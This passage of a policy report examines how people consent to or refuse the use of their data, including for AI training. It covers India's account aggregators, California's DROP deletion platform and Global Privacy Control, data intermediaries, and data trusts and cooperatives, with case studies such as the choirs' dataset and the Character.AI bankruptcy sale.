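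Borrowers can also refuse to use an aggregator more easily than they can refuse to share their data. According to one technology provider's rough figures, cited by Sahamati, uploaded PDFs and scans still accounted for 47 per cent of bank statements in retail lending, compared with 37 per cent for aggregators. A borrower can often avoid the aggregator by uploading a PDF, but the lender then gets the same transactions without a machine-readable limit on their use.

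People probably agree mainly for convenience and better loan terms, but steering and embedded screens better explain why they agree without having heard of aggregators. The available data can't separate these causes, because no lender has published an experiment offering applicants the two routes in random order. The data do show that not all 620 million consents were informed decisions. If lenders added model training to the purposes applicants are asked to accept, a high acceptance rate would be just as ambiguous.

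### The State Bank of India's criticism

Ashwini Kumar Tewari, a managing director of the State Bank of India, the country's largest lender, made a similar point at an industry event in December 2025. He said customers give a single consent that companies then use for loans, wealth management and account openings. "Nobody understands the fine print," Tewari said, as quoted in Outlook Business' *SBI MD Flags Concerns on Account Aggregator's Single Consent Mechanism*. He urged the industry to build safeguards before regulators imposed a ban, as they had on online gaming for money.

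Tewari's claim about single consent is wrong on paper, because Sahamati's code requires a separate consent for each purpose. Tewari may have meant that customers experience the process as a single approval, which is plausible because Sahamati itself had found bad consent screens. The claim that people don't read the terms fits research on cookie banners, but Tewari offered no figures.

The State Bank also has commercial reasons to be sceptical. Aggregators let customers take their bank records to rival lenders, and Sahamati says this reduces the advantage banks get from holding the data. At the time, banks had to send the data at their own expense. These reasons don't make the criticism wrong, and the bank is one of the network's most active members.

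Two days later, Sahamati welcomed the remarks and promised to discuss additional guardrails with its members. Its *Official Statement on the Account Aggregator Consent Mechanism* (2025) cites its fair-use guidelines and code of conduct, but does not dispute the point about single consent or offer evidence that customers understand what they approve. In February 2026, Sahamati revised its templates and its guidance on how data users should word the purpose of a request (*Update to Fair Use Templates*, 2026). Clearer wording would address part of Tewari's complaint, though there is no sign that Sahamati made the change in response to it.

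### Who pays, and who chooses the aggregator

Since 1 December 2026 the network has had a common set of fees. The lender or other data user pays, and customers cannot be charged directly. The data user gets one bill from its aggregator, which keeps its own fee and passes the rest to the data holder and Sahamati (Business Standard, *Account aggregator network gets a rate card; tech middlemen cut out*, 2026). For the first time, banks will earn a standard fee for sharing data, but only if they meet a minimum success rate, which starts at 80 per cent and will rise.

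Because the charges depend on successful fetches, banks and Sahamati now share the aggregators' financial interest in getting customers to approve requests. For Sahamati this is a conflict of interest, because it also sets the limits on how often companies may fetch data and checks whether they comply. But a lender that pays for fetches has a reason not to make unnecessary ones. Which effect is stronger will depend on prices and on how the contract defines a billable fetch. The committee that worked out the model included representatives of data users, data holders and aggregators, but apparently none of customers.

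A separate change gives customers more choice of aggregator. Until now lenders and banks have had to make arrangements with each aggregator separately, and most stopped at four or five, according to an aggregator executive quoted in Business Standard's *Interoperability within AA network may reduce drop-offs at lender's end* (2026). Applicants registered with an aggregator that the lender didn't use had to register with another or abandon the process. Some who dropped out may have had no objection to sharing their data, which is another reason not to read the fulfilment rate as a measure of refusal.

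On 7 October 2026 the governor of the Reserve Bank, Sanjay Malhotra, announced that aggregators would have to work with one another. Customers will be able to view and share information on all their financial assets through any of them, according to The New Indian Express's *RBI allows account aggregator interoperability* (2026). The Reserve Bank's technology company later brought the deadline forward from 31 December to 1 December. Customers may not notice a difference immediately. Business Standard's *Cutoff for interoperability in account aggregator network now December 1* (2026) reports that Sahamati expected participants to finish testing by that date and launch afterwards, and that an industry executive expected some larger banks to take longer.

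Once it works, a customer could stay with an aggregator that explains requests clearly, instead of using whichever one the lender chose. Aggregators would then have some reason to compete for customers on the quality of their consent screens, although their income would still come from data users. The reported plans concern access to accounts, and it is unclear from them whether customers will also see, in one list, the consents they gave earlier through other aggregators. Such a list would make forgotten permissions much easier to find and withdraw.

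## Usage records of opt-outs and authorised agents outside India

India's account aggregators pass on permission from people who want a service, whereas the largest comparable systems in the United States pass on refusals. One sends a deletion request to every registered data broker in California, and another sends a do-not-sell request to each website a person visits. Both reach far more companies than anyone could contact alone, but only about 2 per cent of people use them, and neither stops a company from training AI on data it collected from its own users.

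### California's deletion platform

Data brokers sell personal information about people who mostly aren't their customers. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to send all registered brokers a single request through the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), run by the state privacy regulator, CalPrivacy.

Users prove that they live in California and enter details such as an email address and phone number, which the platform converts into scrambled codes (CalPrivacy, *DROP FAQ*, 2026). Since 1 August, brokers have had to check the list of codes at least every 45 days, scramble their own records in the same way and look for matches. A broker therefore learns who made a request only if it already holds that person's details.

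More than 242,000 people signed up to California's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) in its first eight weeks (PPC Land, *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks*). Growth then slowed, with 345,000 requests by mid-July (Rosemblat and Andrusov, *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) Update*, 2026). About 155,000 more people joined in the following six weeks, as brokers' duty to act took effect, bringing the total above 500,000 (MLex, *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers*, 2026). By late November it had passed 600,000 (Smalley, *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*, 2026). That is about 1.7 per cent of the roughly 35 million Californians who use the internet.

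Low awareness explains part of this. In a survey reported in IAPP's *CalPrivacy discusses DROP enforcement, data broker fee hike*, only 20 per cent of consumers had heard of the regulator, despite a marketing budget of nearly $8 million. If the same proportion of internet users knew about the platform, fewer than one in ten of those who knew had signed up. An executive at the data broker Adstra told Bloomberg Government that regulators misjudge what consumers want. But the sign-up rate is weak evidence that people don't mind brokers having their data, because even those who know about the platform may not know which brokers have it.

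The platform has changed the number of deletion requests brokers receive much more than the number of people who make them. In 2024, when Californians had to contact each broker separately, 145 of about 570 brokers received no deletion requests and another 130 received fewer than 100, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026). Now every broker must check its records against the platform's whole list of requests. Writing to 660 brokers separately would take 110 hours, at ten minutes each.

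By early October, about two months after processing began, 99 per cent of users had had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70 per cent by 100 or more. In November CalPrivacy put the average at more than 200 deletions per user and the total at over 120 million.

These figures come from the brokers. Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, a column published by the privacy company Sirveil, explains that a broker reports one of four outcomes for each request: it deleted the record, opted the person out of sale, found the data exempt or found no match. "Record deleted" can be accurate even if the broker keeps exempt data, information it collected directly from the person, and backup copies. A broker that deleted one phone number is also counted the same as one that deleted a detailed profile. Tobin suggests that CalPrivacy publish the totals for each outcome, which would show how often brokers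 claim an exemption.

Brokers must undergo an outside audit every three years from January 2028, and CalPrivacy is still consulting on the rules. The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) asked readers in June to help test whether brokers comply, but The Markup has apparently not published results yet. The law firm Paul, Weiss puts the penalties at $200 per request per day, so a broker that ignored 600,000 requests could in theory owe $120 million a day. But when processing began, CalPrivacy had mostly pursued brokers that failed to register, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *DROP Is Now Live*.

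The platform could reduce the data that developers can buy for AI training, including any broker data in the unnamed private datasets that OpenAI and Anthropic use. But a broker's deletion doesn't remove copies it has already sold, and the exemptions cover much of the data developers use most. Conversations that a chatbot company collects directly from its users are exempt, as are public records.

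### The Global Privacy Control signal

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is a browser setting that sends every site a person visits a request not to sell or share their data. An earlier signal, Do Not Track, failed because companies could ignore it (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026, *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*). GPC has legal force in at least five US states, and from January 2027 California will require every browser to offer it.

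The available figures measure the number of websites and visits better than the number of people. W3C's *WG New Spec* (2026), a review of the opt-out signal by the web's main standards body, notes that more than 385,000 sites declare support for it. Amazon received about 349.5 million advertising opt-out requests in 2025, mostly from visits by people with the signal switched on. If Amazon counted one request per person per day, fewer than a million people could have produced that total. DataGrail, which sells privacy software, found that under 2 per cent of website visitors send an opt-out signal.

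Researchers can test compliance by sending the opt-out signal from a Californian internet address and recording how sites respond. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, examined 11,708 sites for codes that record whether a visitor has opted out. Among the 3,226 that appeared to sell or share data and used such codes, 44 per cent recorded the opt-out correctly in December 2023 and 45 per cent did so four months later. In DataGrail's tests, 69 per cent of sites failed to comply in 2024, down from 75 per cent the year before.

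A site can record an opt-out correctly and still fail to pass it on to advertisers. In *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) traced opt-outs from 7,896 popular sites to the advertising companies on those sites in late 2025. They found that 82.7 per cent of the advertisers never received either of the industry's two standard consent codes. Opting out by any method, including consent banners, only slightly reduced how many advertising files and tracking pixels loaded.

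The privacy firm webXray reported in 2026 that 55 per cent of more than 7,000 sites set advertising cookies despite an opt-out signal. Google set them in 86 per cent of cases, Meta in 69 per cent and Microsoft in 50 per cent, according to The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds* (2026). Google replied that the audit misunderstood its products, and Microsoft said it needs some cookies for operational purposes. webXray has a commercial interest because it markets its tool to lawyers who sue over privacy violations (Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*).

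The companies have a point, because a cookie doesn't prove that anyone sold data. Californian law also allows sites to share data with service providers that are barred from using it for their own business. Aziz and Wilson dealt with this by studying only companies that the sites list as authorised to sell their advertising space. Even so, such a company can lawfully show an advertisement to someone who has opted out. The W3C review cites other research in which the signal reduced one class of cookies by 30 per cent on average. The signal evidently has some effect, but people who switch it on can't tell which companies obey it.

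Some companies may also be obeying opt-out signals from only some users. US senator Ron Wyden has told state attorneys general that companies use flawed location data to decide which opt-outs to ignore. A Californian would lose the protection if a site wrongly placed them in a state without an opt-out law.

GPC is an opt-out from sale and sharing, so it doesn't cover a company that trains AI on its own users' data, and extending it would be difficult. The W3C reviewers were concerned that the design is closely tied to particular American laws and has no built-in way to add other preferences. GPC's editors would instead create a separate, similar signal for each new purpose. A signal for AI training would then need its own legal backing, and would be just as hard to pass from the first company to the others.

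AI assistants that act for people could make that problem worse. A browser can attach a refusal to every request it sends. But Kochar and colleagues describe an assistant that asks a travel agent's software to book a trip, and that software then passes the user's name and travel dates to a hotel's software. The user may know only about the first assistant. The researchers built eight prototypes to demonstrate a remedy, some of which pass people's preferences along with the data.

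### Authorised agents and official registers

Californians can also authorise a person or company to make privacy requests for them. The state doesn't accredit these agents, so it has no register it could use to count them. A business may ask the agent for proof of permission, and may also contact the consumer to confirm it. This guards against impostors, but someone whose agent writes to 40 companies could receive 40 confirmation requests.

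The EU registers data intermediaries under its Data Governance Act of 2022. An organisation must notify a national authority before it offers intermediation services between businesses or between individuals and businesses. It can also ask the authority to confirm that it meets the Act's conditions and, if it does, the organisation may display a common logo. This helps companies check that an intermediary is genuine, but the list of providers doesn't show how many people use them or whether any has delivered an objection to AI training.

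The Digital Omnibus, the reform package that also contains the proposed rules on AI training, would make registration voluntary. According to the UK government, the Commission's proposal would no longer require an intermediary to be a separate legal entity from the company's other businesses. This would reduce costs for small intermediaries, some of which might otherwise never open, but it would weaken a safeguard against conflicts of interest. That safeguard matters most if a company that wants people's data also runs the service through which they grant access to it.

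Britain has no register, and it is unclear whether people there can delegate their data rights, including the right to object. An intermediary therefore can't be sure that a developer must accept an objection it sends on someone's behalf. If the developer rejects a person's objection, the law explicitly allows that person to appoint someone to complain to the regulator or seek compensation for them.

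Most evidence on how British intermediaries fare comes from the organisations involved. The UK government's *Data intermediaries* (2025) summarises 59 responses to a call for evidence, including some from intermediaries, companies that hold data, researchers and law firms. Many said that companies discourage requests by asking for too much information or making the process hard to find. Companies said they need to check whether requests are genuine. Both explanations could be true of the same company. The responses can identify obstacles, but a self-selected group of 59 can't show how often companies reject requests.

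Worker Info Exchange, which acts for gig workers, has submitted thousands of requests for the data that companies hold about these workers. The workers had a specific reason to delegate, since they wanted to challenge decisions about their work. Other benefits may be too small to attract many people. Britain's competition regulator estimated that requiring Google to make search data easier to transfer would be worth about £1 million a year to users if another 50,000 to 100,000 people took it up, or £10 to £20 a year each.

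In 2026 the government set out several possible reforms. It could amend data protection law to make clear that people can delegate these rights, introduce EU-style registration, or create a British authorisation scheme that might require companies to accept requests from approved intermediaries. It could also require the largest digital firms to provide automatic data transfers, or set up a scheme without legislation. The consultation focuses on moving data to new services, and automatic transfers would not help someone who wants to refuse AI training. Amending the law would help more, because it would cover the right to object. Requiring companies to accept such objections would address the obstruction respondents described.

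### Missing figures on AI training

Meta, LinkedIn, OpenAI and Anthropic let at least some of their users object to AI training or switch it off. None of them appears to publish the proportion who do. They could presumably count these choices, since they have to record each one to apply it, and Amazon already publishes its total for advertising opt-outs.

A single opt-out percentage would still be ambiguous. Suppose 3 per cent of a chatbot's users had switched training off. If all users had seen the setting, 97 per cent would have knowingly left training on. If only 6 per cent had seen it, half of those people would have opted out. To tell these cases apart, a company would need to publish how many people saw the setting as well as how many changed it.

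The figures would also show how much defaults matter for AI training outside an experiment. Anthropic, for instance, could have recorded how many users changed its preselected setting in 2025. Meta relies on a right to object in Europe, so the number of objections it rejected would matter too.

Outsiders can't tell how much refusals change the training data either. People who opt out may write more than average, or discuss more sensitive subjects. If the 3 per cent of users who opted out produced 15 per cent of the conversations, their refusal would noticeably change what the company could train on, but it would have almost no effect if they hardly used the service.

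Surveys can't replace these records, but studies that let people set conditions can reveal preferences hidden by a low opt-out rate. The Swiss experiment on donating chats, for example, revealed objections to commercial use.

### Signals to web crawlers speak for site owners

People described on web pages have even less control, because the usual way to refuse AI crawlers is a file that the site's operator publishes, called robots.txt. It lists the pages that particular crawlers should not copy. In the EU, a machine-readable refusal can have legal force under copyright law, but that law protects the owner of the rights in a text or photo, who is often not the person described or shown.

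Suppose a local newspaper publishes a story about a woman's bankruptcy. If the newspaper allows crawlers, she can't use robots.txt to stop them. If it blocks them, her privacy may still not be protected, because the newspaper may be doing so to sell its archive to an AI developer, and her story could then enter the training data under a licence.

Many of the refusals that Lawenda found on European sites were a web platform's default, so often not even the site owner had made the decision. A count of these refusals is therefore weak evidence of what site owners want, and even weaker evidence of what the people on their pages want.

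Compliance with robots.txt is also harder to audit than compliance with GPC. A researcher can send a privacy signal and watch how a site responds, but robots.txt doesn't block anything, and the copying happens on the crawler's side. The site owner's server log can show that a named crawler copied a forbidden page. It can't reliably identify a crawler that poses as an ordinary browser, or show that a developer got the same page from an archive, so a log with no visible violations doesn't prove compliance. A new refusal also doesn't remove copies that developers or archives already hold.

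### Uptake under different designs

The available figures count different things, so the denominators matter as much as the percentages:

| Design | System | Uptake | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in with optional boxes | Cookie banner on a German shopping site, 2018–19 | 0.16% accepted | Visitors who accepted or refused everything |
| Opt-in with a question people had to answer | Swiss study of donating chats for AI training, 2026 | 91.7% agreed | 205 participants |
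| Opt-out, one company at a time | Deletion requests to Californian data brokers, 2024 | 275 brokers received fewer than 100 requests each | About 570 registered brokers |
| Opt-out in a chatbot's settings | AI training by OpenAI and Anthropic | No published rate | Users who saw the setting would be the best denominator |
| Single request through a browser | GPC and similar signals | Under 2% | Website visitors |
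| Single request through a public platform | DROP, November 2026 | About 1.7% | About 35 million Californian internet users |

As in the experiments on defaults, few people act unless a system makes them answer. Letting people reach many companies with one request doesn't change that, but it makes the choices of those who do act much more effective. Each DROP request reaches more than 600 companies, most of which the user has probably never heard of.

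Developers can't ask everyone mentioned on scraped pages for consent, so a single request that every AI developer had to honour would be more practical than opt-in. California's platform offers a legal model for this, but its technical method would work poorly on web text. Data brokers organise their records by email address, phone number and similar identifiers, which they can match against a list. A web page may give only a name that thousands of people share, or describe someone without naming them. To find the right passages, a developer would need more information about the person than most deletion requests contain.

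## Data trusts and cooperatives: the economic argument and the case reports

A developer can learn a lot about a person from data that similar people share, even if every company obeys that person's refusal to share their own. A lender that trains a model on thousands of taxi drivers' accounts can estimate whether another driver, who never agreed to training, will repay a loan. Some economists and lawyers conclude that people should decide about their data together, through a trust or cooperative. Their argument is strong where people closely resemble one another and weaker elsewhere. Few organisations have tried this, most of them are small, and none appears to have changed a large AI developer's terms.

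### Why one person's refusal can protect so little

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models this spillover mathematically. Each person has a trait, such as their income or risk of illness, that a platform wants to predict and the person would rather keep private. The platform buys data to improve its predictions. A person's loss depends on how accurately the platform can predict their trait, regardless of whose data it uses.

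Suppose Asha and Bela are twins whose traits have a correlation of 0.9, about as high as for identical twins' heights. Asha shares data that reveals her trait exactly, and the platform uses it to guess Bela's. The guess removes a share of the variance in Bela's trait (the statistical measure of the platform's uncertainty) equal to the correlation squared:

0.9² = 0.81, which leaves 1 − 0.81 = 0.19

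If Bela refuses to share, she therefore keeps only 19 per cent of the variance hidden.

The price of Bela's data falls too. If she values her privacy about the trait at $100, she should accept anything above $19 once Asha has shared, because Asha's sharing has already done the other $81 of harm. Asha should also accept $19 if she expects Bela to sell. If complete knowledge of each twin's trait is worth $60 to the platform, it can pay $38 in total for information worth $120, while the twins lose privacy they value at $200.

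Neither twin would sell for $19 if she expected the other to refuse, and the model assumes that the platform can steer people towards the outcome it prefers. In this example, the platform could profit even without steering them. It could pay Asha her full $100, learn her trait (worth $60) and 81 per cent of Bela's (worth $48.60), and make a profit of $8.60. Bela would lose $81 and receive no payment.

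The effect is smaller in more realistic conditions. Acemoglu and colleagues' formal model treats each person's data as a noisy measurement of the trait. With the noise they assume, Bela could sell her data for $50 if Asha refused to share and for about $22 if Asha shared, a fall of 56 per cent instead of 81. Most people also resemble each other much less than twins do. At a correlation of 0.3, Asha's data would leave 91 per cent of the variance in Bela's trait hidden. Data from many such people would reveal more, but if every pair in a population had a correlation of 0.3, everyone else's data together could reveal at most 30 per cent of the variance in one person's trait. So the argument applies best to genetic data and to close-knit groups, such as drivers who work for the same app in the same city.

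The economic argument also concerns prediction. Other people's data can't teach a model Bela's passport number or the exact words of her private messages. So if she is worried about memorisation, her own refusal protects her well, provided that the developer obeys it and has no other copy of her data.

Dirk Bergemann, Alessandro Bonatti and Tan Gan studied the same problem independently in *The Economics of Social Data* (2022). In their model, consumers are all alike, and companies use the data to charge each of them a different price. As the number of consumers grows, the company that collects the data can keep all the value of the information, because each person's data adds so little new information. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the losses can be much larger when people differ, because those who care little about privacy sell their data at low prices and reveal information about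 similar people who care a lot. Competition doesn't reliably help. A rival platform can attract some users because fewer people like them have shared data there, but dividing users between two platforms can make both services worse.

### What changes when a group decides

If the twins decide together, they compare every offer with their combined loss. If each valued her privacy at $100, they would refuse to sell, because the platform would never pay the $200 they want. If each valued it at only $40, a sale could benefit everyone, and bargaining together would mainly raise the price.

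| Value each twin puts on privacy | If they sell separately | If they decide together |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | Both sell, for $38 in total | They refuse, because the data is worth only $120 to the platform |
| $40 | Both sell, for $15.20 in total | Both sell, for between $80 and $120 in total |

This works only if the collective controls the data, so that Asha can't sell hers separately, and the platform can't get a good substitute. If the twins had a triplet with the same correlation who sold her data, she would expose 81 per cent of the variance in each twin's trait, whatever the twins decided. Because the resemblance that makes a collective useful also makes it easy to undercut, the collective has to include most of the people who resemble its members, or the law has to bind those outside it.

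Members of a data trust or cooperative would probably have little influence over a general language model, because they could supply only a small share of its training text. If 100,000 members each contributed a million tokens of writing, roughly the length of several novels, the total of 100 billion tokens would be at most 1 per cent of the text that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra. Patients with a rare disease would have far more influence over a model for diagnosing it, because the developer might have no other source of data.

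Acemoglu and colleagues propose that an intermediary could also protect people who refuse to share their data. It would transform the sharers' data so that it revealed nothing about the refusers, but to do this it would need the refusers' data too. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that everyone would have to trust the intermediary completely. The method also relies on knowing the correlations between measurable traits, and nobody knows these for trillions of tokens of prose.

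### What a trust adds in law

A cooperative can bargain as well as a trust can, but a trust adds duties that courts already know how to enforce. In English law, trustees must avoid conflicts of interest, take reasonable care, treat beneficiaries fairly and account for their actions. They may not profit from their position unless the trust's terms or the law allow it. Beneficiaries can ask a court to remove a trustee who breaks these duties, even if nobody foresaw the misconduct when the trust began. This protection would matter if, for example, a developer offered a trustee a well-paid advisory post during negotiations.

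A trust needs property to hold, and English law doesn't generally treat information as property. A trust can hold copyright in members' recordings or writing, or rights under a contract. It might also exercise members' data protection rights, where the law lets people delegate them. Which rights it has affects its bargaining power. A trustee with copyright can license it to one developer and sue another for unauthorised copying, subject to copyright's exceptions. If the trustee can exercise only rights of access and objection, it has to find each company that holds the data and send it a request.

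Rules for leaving a data trust are harder to design. A developer has little reason to pay for data that members can withdraw at any time, but members who can't leave have again lost control of their data, this time to the trust. A trust could compromise by granting one-year licences and letting members leave before each renewal, though leaving wouldn't undo earlier training.

### Many trusts, one trust or an assembly

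Sylvie Delacroix, a legal scholar, and Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, proposed an ecosystem of competing trusts in *Bottom-up Data Trusts* (2019). One trust might share data generously for medical research while another kept it almost entirely private. People would join whichever suited them and could switch. Professional trustees would evaluate each request for data, so people would only have to choose a trust.

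The proposal respects differences in what people want, but it only works if they sign up. Few Californians have joined even the state's free deletion platform, which requires much less of them than choosing a trustee. Competition between trusts could also weaken them. If Asha joined a permissive trust and Bela a strict one, the permissive trust's licences would expose most of what Bela's trustees were protecting. The two trusts could agree on common terms for data that reveals a lot about other people, but they would then offer less choice.

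*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) instead proposes a single public trust in a country with many AI developers, such as the United States or Britain. The trust would scrape the web and collect people's ratings of AI answers, then license the data to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. The money could support artists or people who lose work to AI. The amount per resident would be small. If a developer earned $50 billion a year and paid 1 per cent, the trust would receive $500 million, or about $1.50 for each US resident.

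Chan and colleagues think a ban on private scraping is infeasible, so the trust would have to persuade developers to use only its data and then verify that they did. They suggest three technical checks:

- The trust hides secret input-output pairs in the data and later tests whether the model has learned them.
- The developer hands over saved versions of the model from different points in training, and the trust repeats some of the steps between them.
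- The company that supplies the computers confirms that the model in use is the one the trust checked.

The researchers acknowledge several weaknesses. They don't know whether any method of hiding the pairs would meet all their requirements, and the repeated-training check has no formal guarantee of security. If only the developer has the final weights, the trust can do little to confirm which model is in use. The checks would be expensive, small teams could evade them, and developers or governments might gain control of the board. Better synthetic data would also reduce the trust's bargaining power, which they give as a reason to set it up early. Developers have since collected trillions more tokens, which a trust created now couldn't take back.

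A public trust could represent people who never sign up for anything, but it could also override their wishes. Chan and colleagues consider letting platform users choose to transfer their data, but worry that few would, so they also raise the possibility of a government mandate. Under a mandate, people would have some say through the trust's board but no individual right to refuse, which is a serious drawback for anyone who objects to training itself.

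Kyi and colleagues propose choosing the decision-makers at random, which avoids having to recruit millions of members. Their assemblies would mirror the affected population, hear from several sides and decide whether to consent and on what conditions. Ireland has used similar assemblies on abortion and same-sex marriage. As evidence that groups can agree, they cite an experiment in which participants negotiated shared privacy settings and reached agreement in 97.5 per cent of scenarios, in a little over three minutes on average. Those questions were much simpler than whether a company may train on a country's public posts. The proposal is speculative, and no assembly has yet made such a decision. European and Indian law also treat consent as an individual's own act, so an assembly could not consent on anyone's behalf without new legislation.

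### What happened when people tried

The best-known attempts involved very different numbers of people and kinds of data:

| Project | People involved | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government-backed pilots, 2018–19 | Organisations in three projects | Public funding | Designs and legal advice |
| Toronto's civic data trust, 2018–19 | No members | Proposed by Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google | Abandoned before it opened |
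| Te Hiku Media's Māori speech collection, from 2018 | About 2,500 speakers | Turned down an outside company's offer | Speech recognition under Māori control |
| Choral Data Trust Experiment, 2024–25 | 15 choirs | Run by a London gallery; no published licence income | A dataset with its own licence |

In the British pilots, the Open Data Institute, a non-profit, looked at data on food waste, the illegal wildlife trade and city services in Greenwich. Little of this was personal data that individuals might want to bargain over. The institute's legal advisers thought trust law was a poor fit and favoured contracts or companies. Later pilots, funded by the Data Trusts Initiative that Delacroix and Lawrence helped start, were closer to their proposal. They explored trusts for a town in Devon, a Scottish birth cohort and family doctors' records. None appears to have licensed data for AI training.

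The pilot on doctors' records followed a much larger collective refusal that no trust had organised. In June 2021 more than a million people in England opted out of having their medical records shared for research and planning, shortly before a new national collection was due to begin. In July the government postponed the collection indefinitely. Doctors and privacy groups had also opposed the scheme, so the opt-outs don't fully explain the postponement. But they show that people will act in large numbers if they have a deadline, a single form and a body that holds records they care about.

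Toronto's trust was supposed to approve uses of data collected in a new waterfront district full of sensors. People walking down a street can't sign a consent form, which makes this the case most like web scraping. But Sidewalk Labs, the company that wanted to build the district, had designed the trust, and critics asked why a private developer should write the rules for public space. The company also said that it wouldn't be a trust in the legal sense. In October 2019, Sidewalk Labs agreed with the public agency in charge of the site to drop the idea and rely on existing and future public regulation. The project ended in May 2020, and the company blamed economic uncertainty.

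Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days, which it could use to train speech recognition for the Māori language. When an outside company offered to pay for recordings, Te Hiku refused because it wanted Māori people to benefit first from tools built on their language. It could enforce that decision for its own recordings, but not for Māori recordings held by others. OpenAI later reported training its Whisper speech model on more than 1,000 hours of Māori audio from the web.

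### The choirs' dataset

The most complete account of people helping to set terms for AI training comes from a group of British singers. In 2024 the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst wrote a songbook for training AI and recorded 15 community choirs performing it. Engineers at Stability AI and the French music institute IRCAM helped build the models, according to *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (2024). The Serpentine gallery in London exhibited the results as The Call, which the gallery's *Holly Herndon & Mat Dryhurst* describes as a way to distribute power between the singers and those who train the models.

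The organisers gathered the singers' views through a survey and Polis, an online tool where people vote for or against one another's short statements. They also hired a data steward to help the choirs take part in decisions. Participants cast more than 700 votes on Polis, but each person can vote on many statements, so there may have been far fewer voters. If the average participant voted on 20 statements, about 35 people voted.

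The dataset's licence, Serpentine (2025), followed in January 2025, and ScanCode's public database of licences classes it as non-commercial. Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Dataset Card for UK Choral AI Dataset* lists 483 recordings, about 240 gigabytes in full quality, as licensed for machine learning research and development. The licence came after the survey, which suggests that the singers influenced its terms. Establishing how much would require comparing their votes with each clause and asking whether the organisers would have accepted a vote against releasing the recordings at all.

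The project wasn't a trust in the strict sense. The title of Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Choral Data 'Trust' Experiment White Paper* (2025) puts the word in quotation marks, and the dataset card names a company, SG Commerce Limited, as the intermediary. *Pioneering a Trusted Data Intermediary for AI Model Training* also reports difficulties with participation and legal limits. Still, the choirs met two of the conditions for bargaining. Nobody else had recordings of these songs, and the people who wanted to train on them needed the singers' cooperation. The choirs didn't face a developer that could abandon negotiations and scrape other choirs' recordings instead.

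No data trust or cooperative appears to have published a paid licence for training on its members' personal data in 2025 or 2026. The nearest commercial equivalent is a copyright licence from Stim, a Swedish society that collects royalties for songwriters. Stim launched the licence in September 2025, and it lets AI companies train on members' music for a fee. Stim had advantages that a new data trust would lack, including tens of thousands of existing members and rights that courts recognise.

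The choirs' example shows that a group can agree on terms. The cases also fit the economic theory reasonably well. Te Hiku and the choirs controlled recordings made for a particular purpose, while the Toronto trust would have had no members who could withhold the data it governed. With so few cases, though, money, leadership or luck could explain the differences just as well.

### What could a trustee have refused at Character.AI?

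Character.AI runs an app where people talk to AI characters, including some that pose as therapists. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The bankruptcy put private chats from more than 21 million US accounts up for sale, including over 2.1 million accounts belonging to minors, according to the California Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

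Users had reason to expect privacy. Character.AI wrote in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). One of its chatbots claimed that it would share nothing without the user's permission. But the Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" because other parts of it suggested the company could sell at least some chats (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*).

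Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that state attorneys general set nine conditions for the Character.AI sale, and that the company's draft contract left out all of them. On 16 November a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs, signed a $10 million contract that went further, requiring a court order that would let the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Rijo (2026) adds in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that Character.AI's privacy promises would lapse when the sale closed, and that the buyer made no promises about what it would do afterwards. The Oregon Department of Justice objected in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) that the buyer wouldn't have to honour users' requests to delete their data.

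This pressure had some effect. A privacy ombudsman took up the case on 18 November to advise the court. By the end of the auction, Smirks and Pangs had raised its bid to more than $32 million, and the terms excluded the accounts and data of users under 18, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The company denies that this is a sale to a data buyer and says the chats are moving so that users can keep their accounts and characters. Even if so, an owner that keeps the chats for its users can also train on them. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

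Nobody in these proceedings had a duty to act only for the users. The attorneys general represent the public, and the ombudsman can only advise. Whether a trustee could have done more depends on what the trust held.

A trustee with authority to exercise members' data rights could have requested deletion for all of them as soon as the company ran into trouble, at least in states that give people that right. Once the sale was under way, the trustee could have objected in court, as the states did, but could not have vetoed it.

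A trust that held the rights in users' messages and licensed them to Character.AI would have been in a stronger position, because the company could then have sold only its licence. Bankruptcy courts can often override a clause that bars a company from transferring a contract, but many copyright licences are an exception. The trust would probably have no copyright in the chatbot's replies, because American law doesn't protect text that a machine produced alone, but users' messages are usually more revealing.

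Character.AI is also selling models it has already trained on users' chats, which is a separate problem. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, reports that the states asked the court to exclude models trained on certain sensitive data from the sale. The states cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had ordered companies to destroy such models. A trustee could have asked for the same right in the original licence. It might have been practical to enforce, since Character.AI told the buyer that it had kept records of the sources of each model's training data and the consents that applied.

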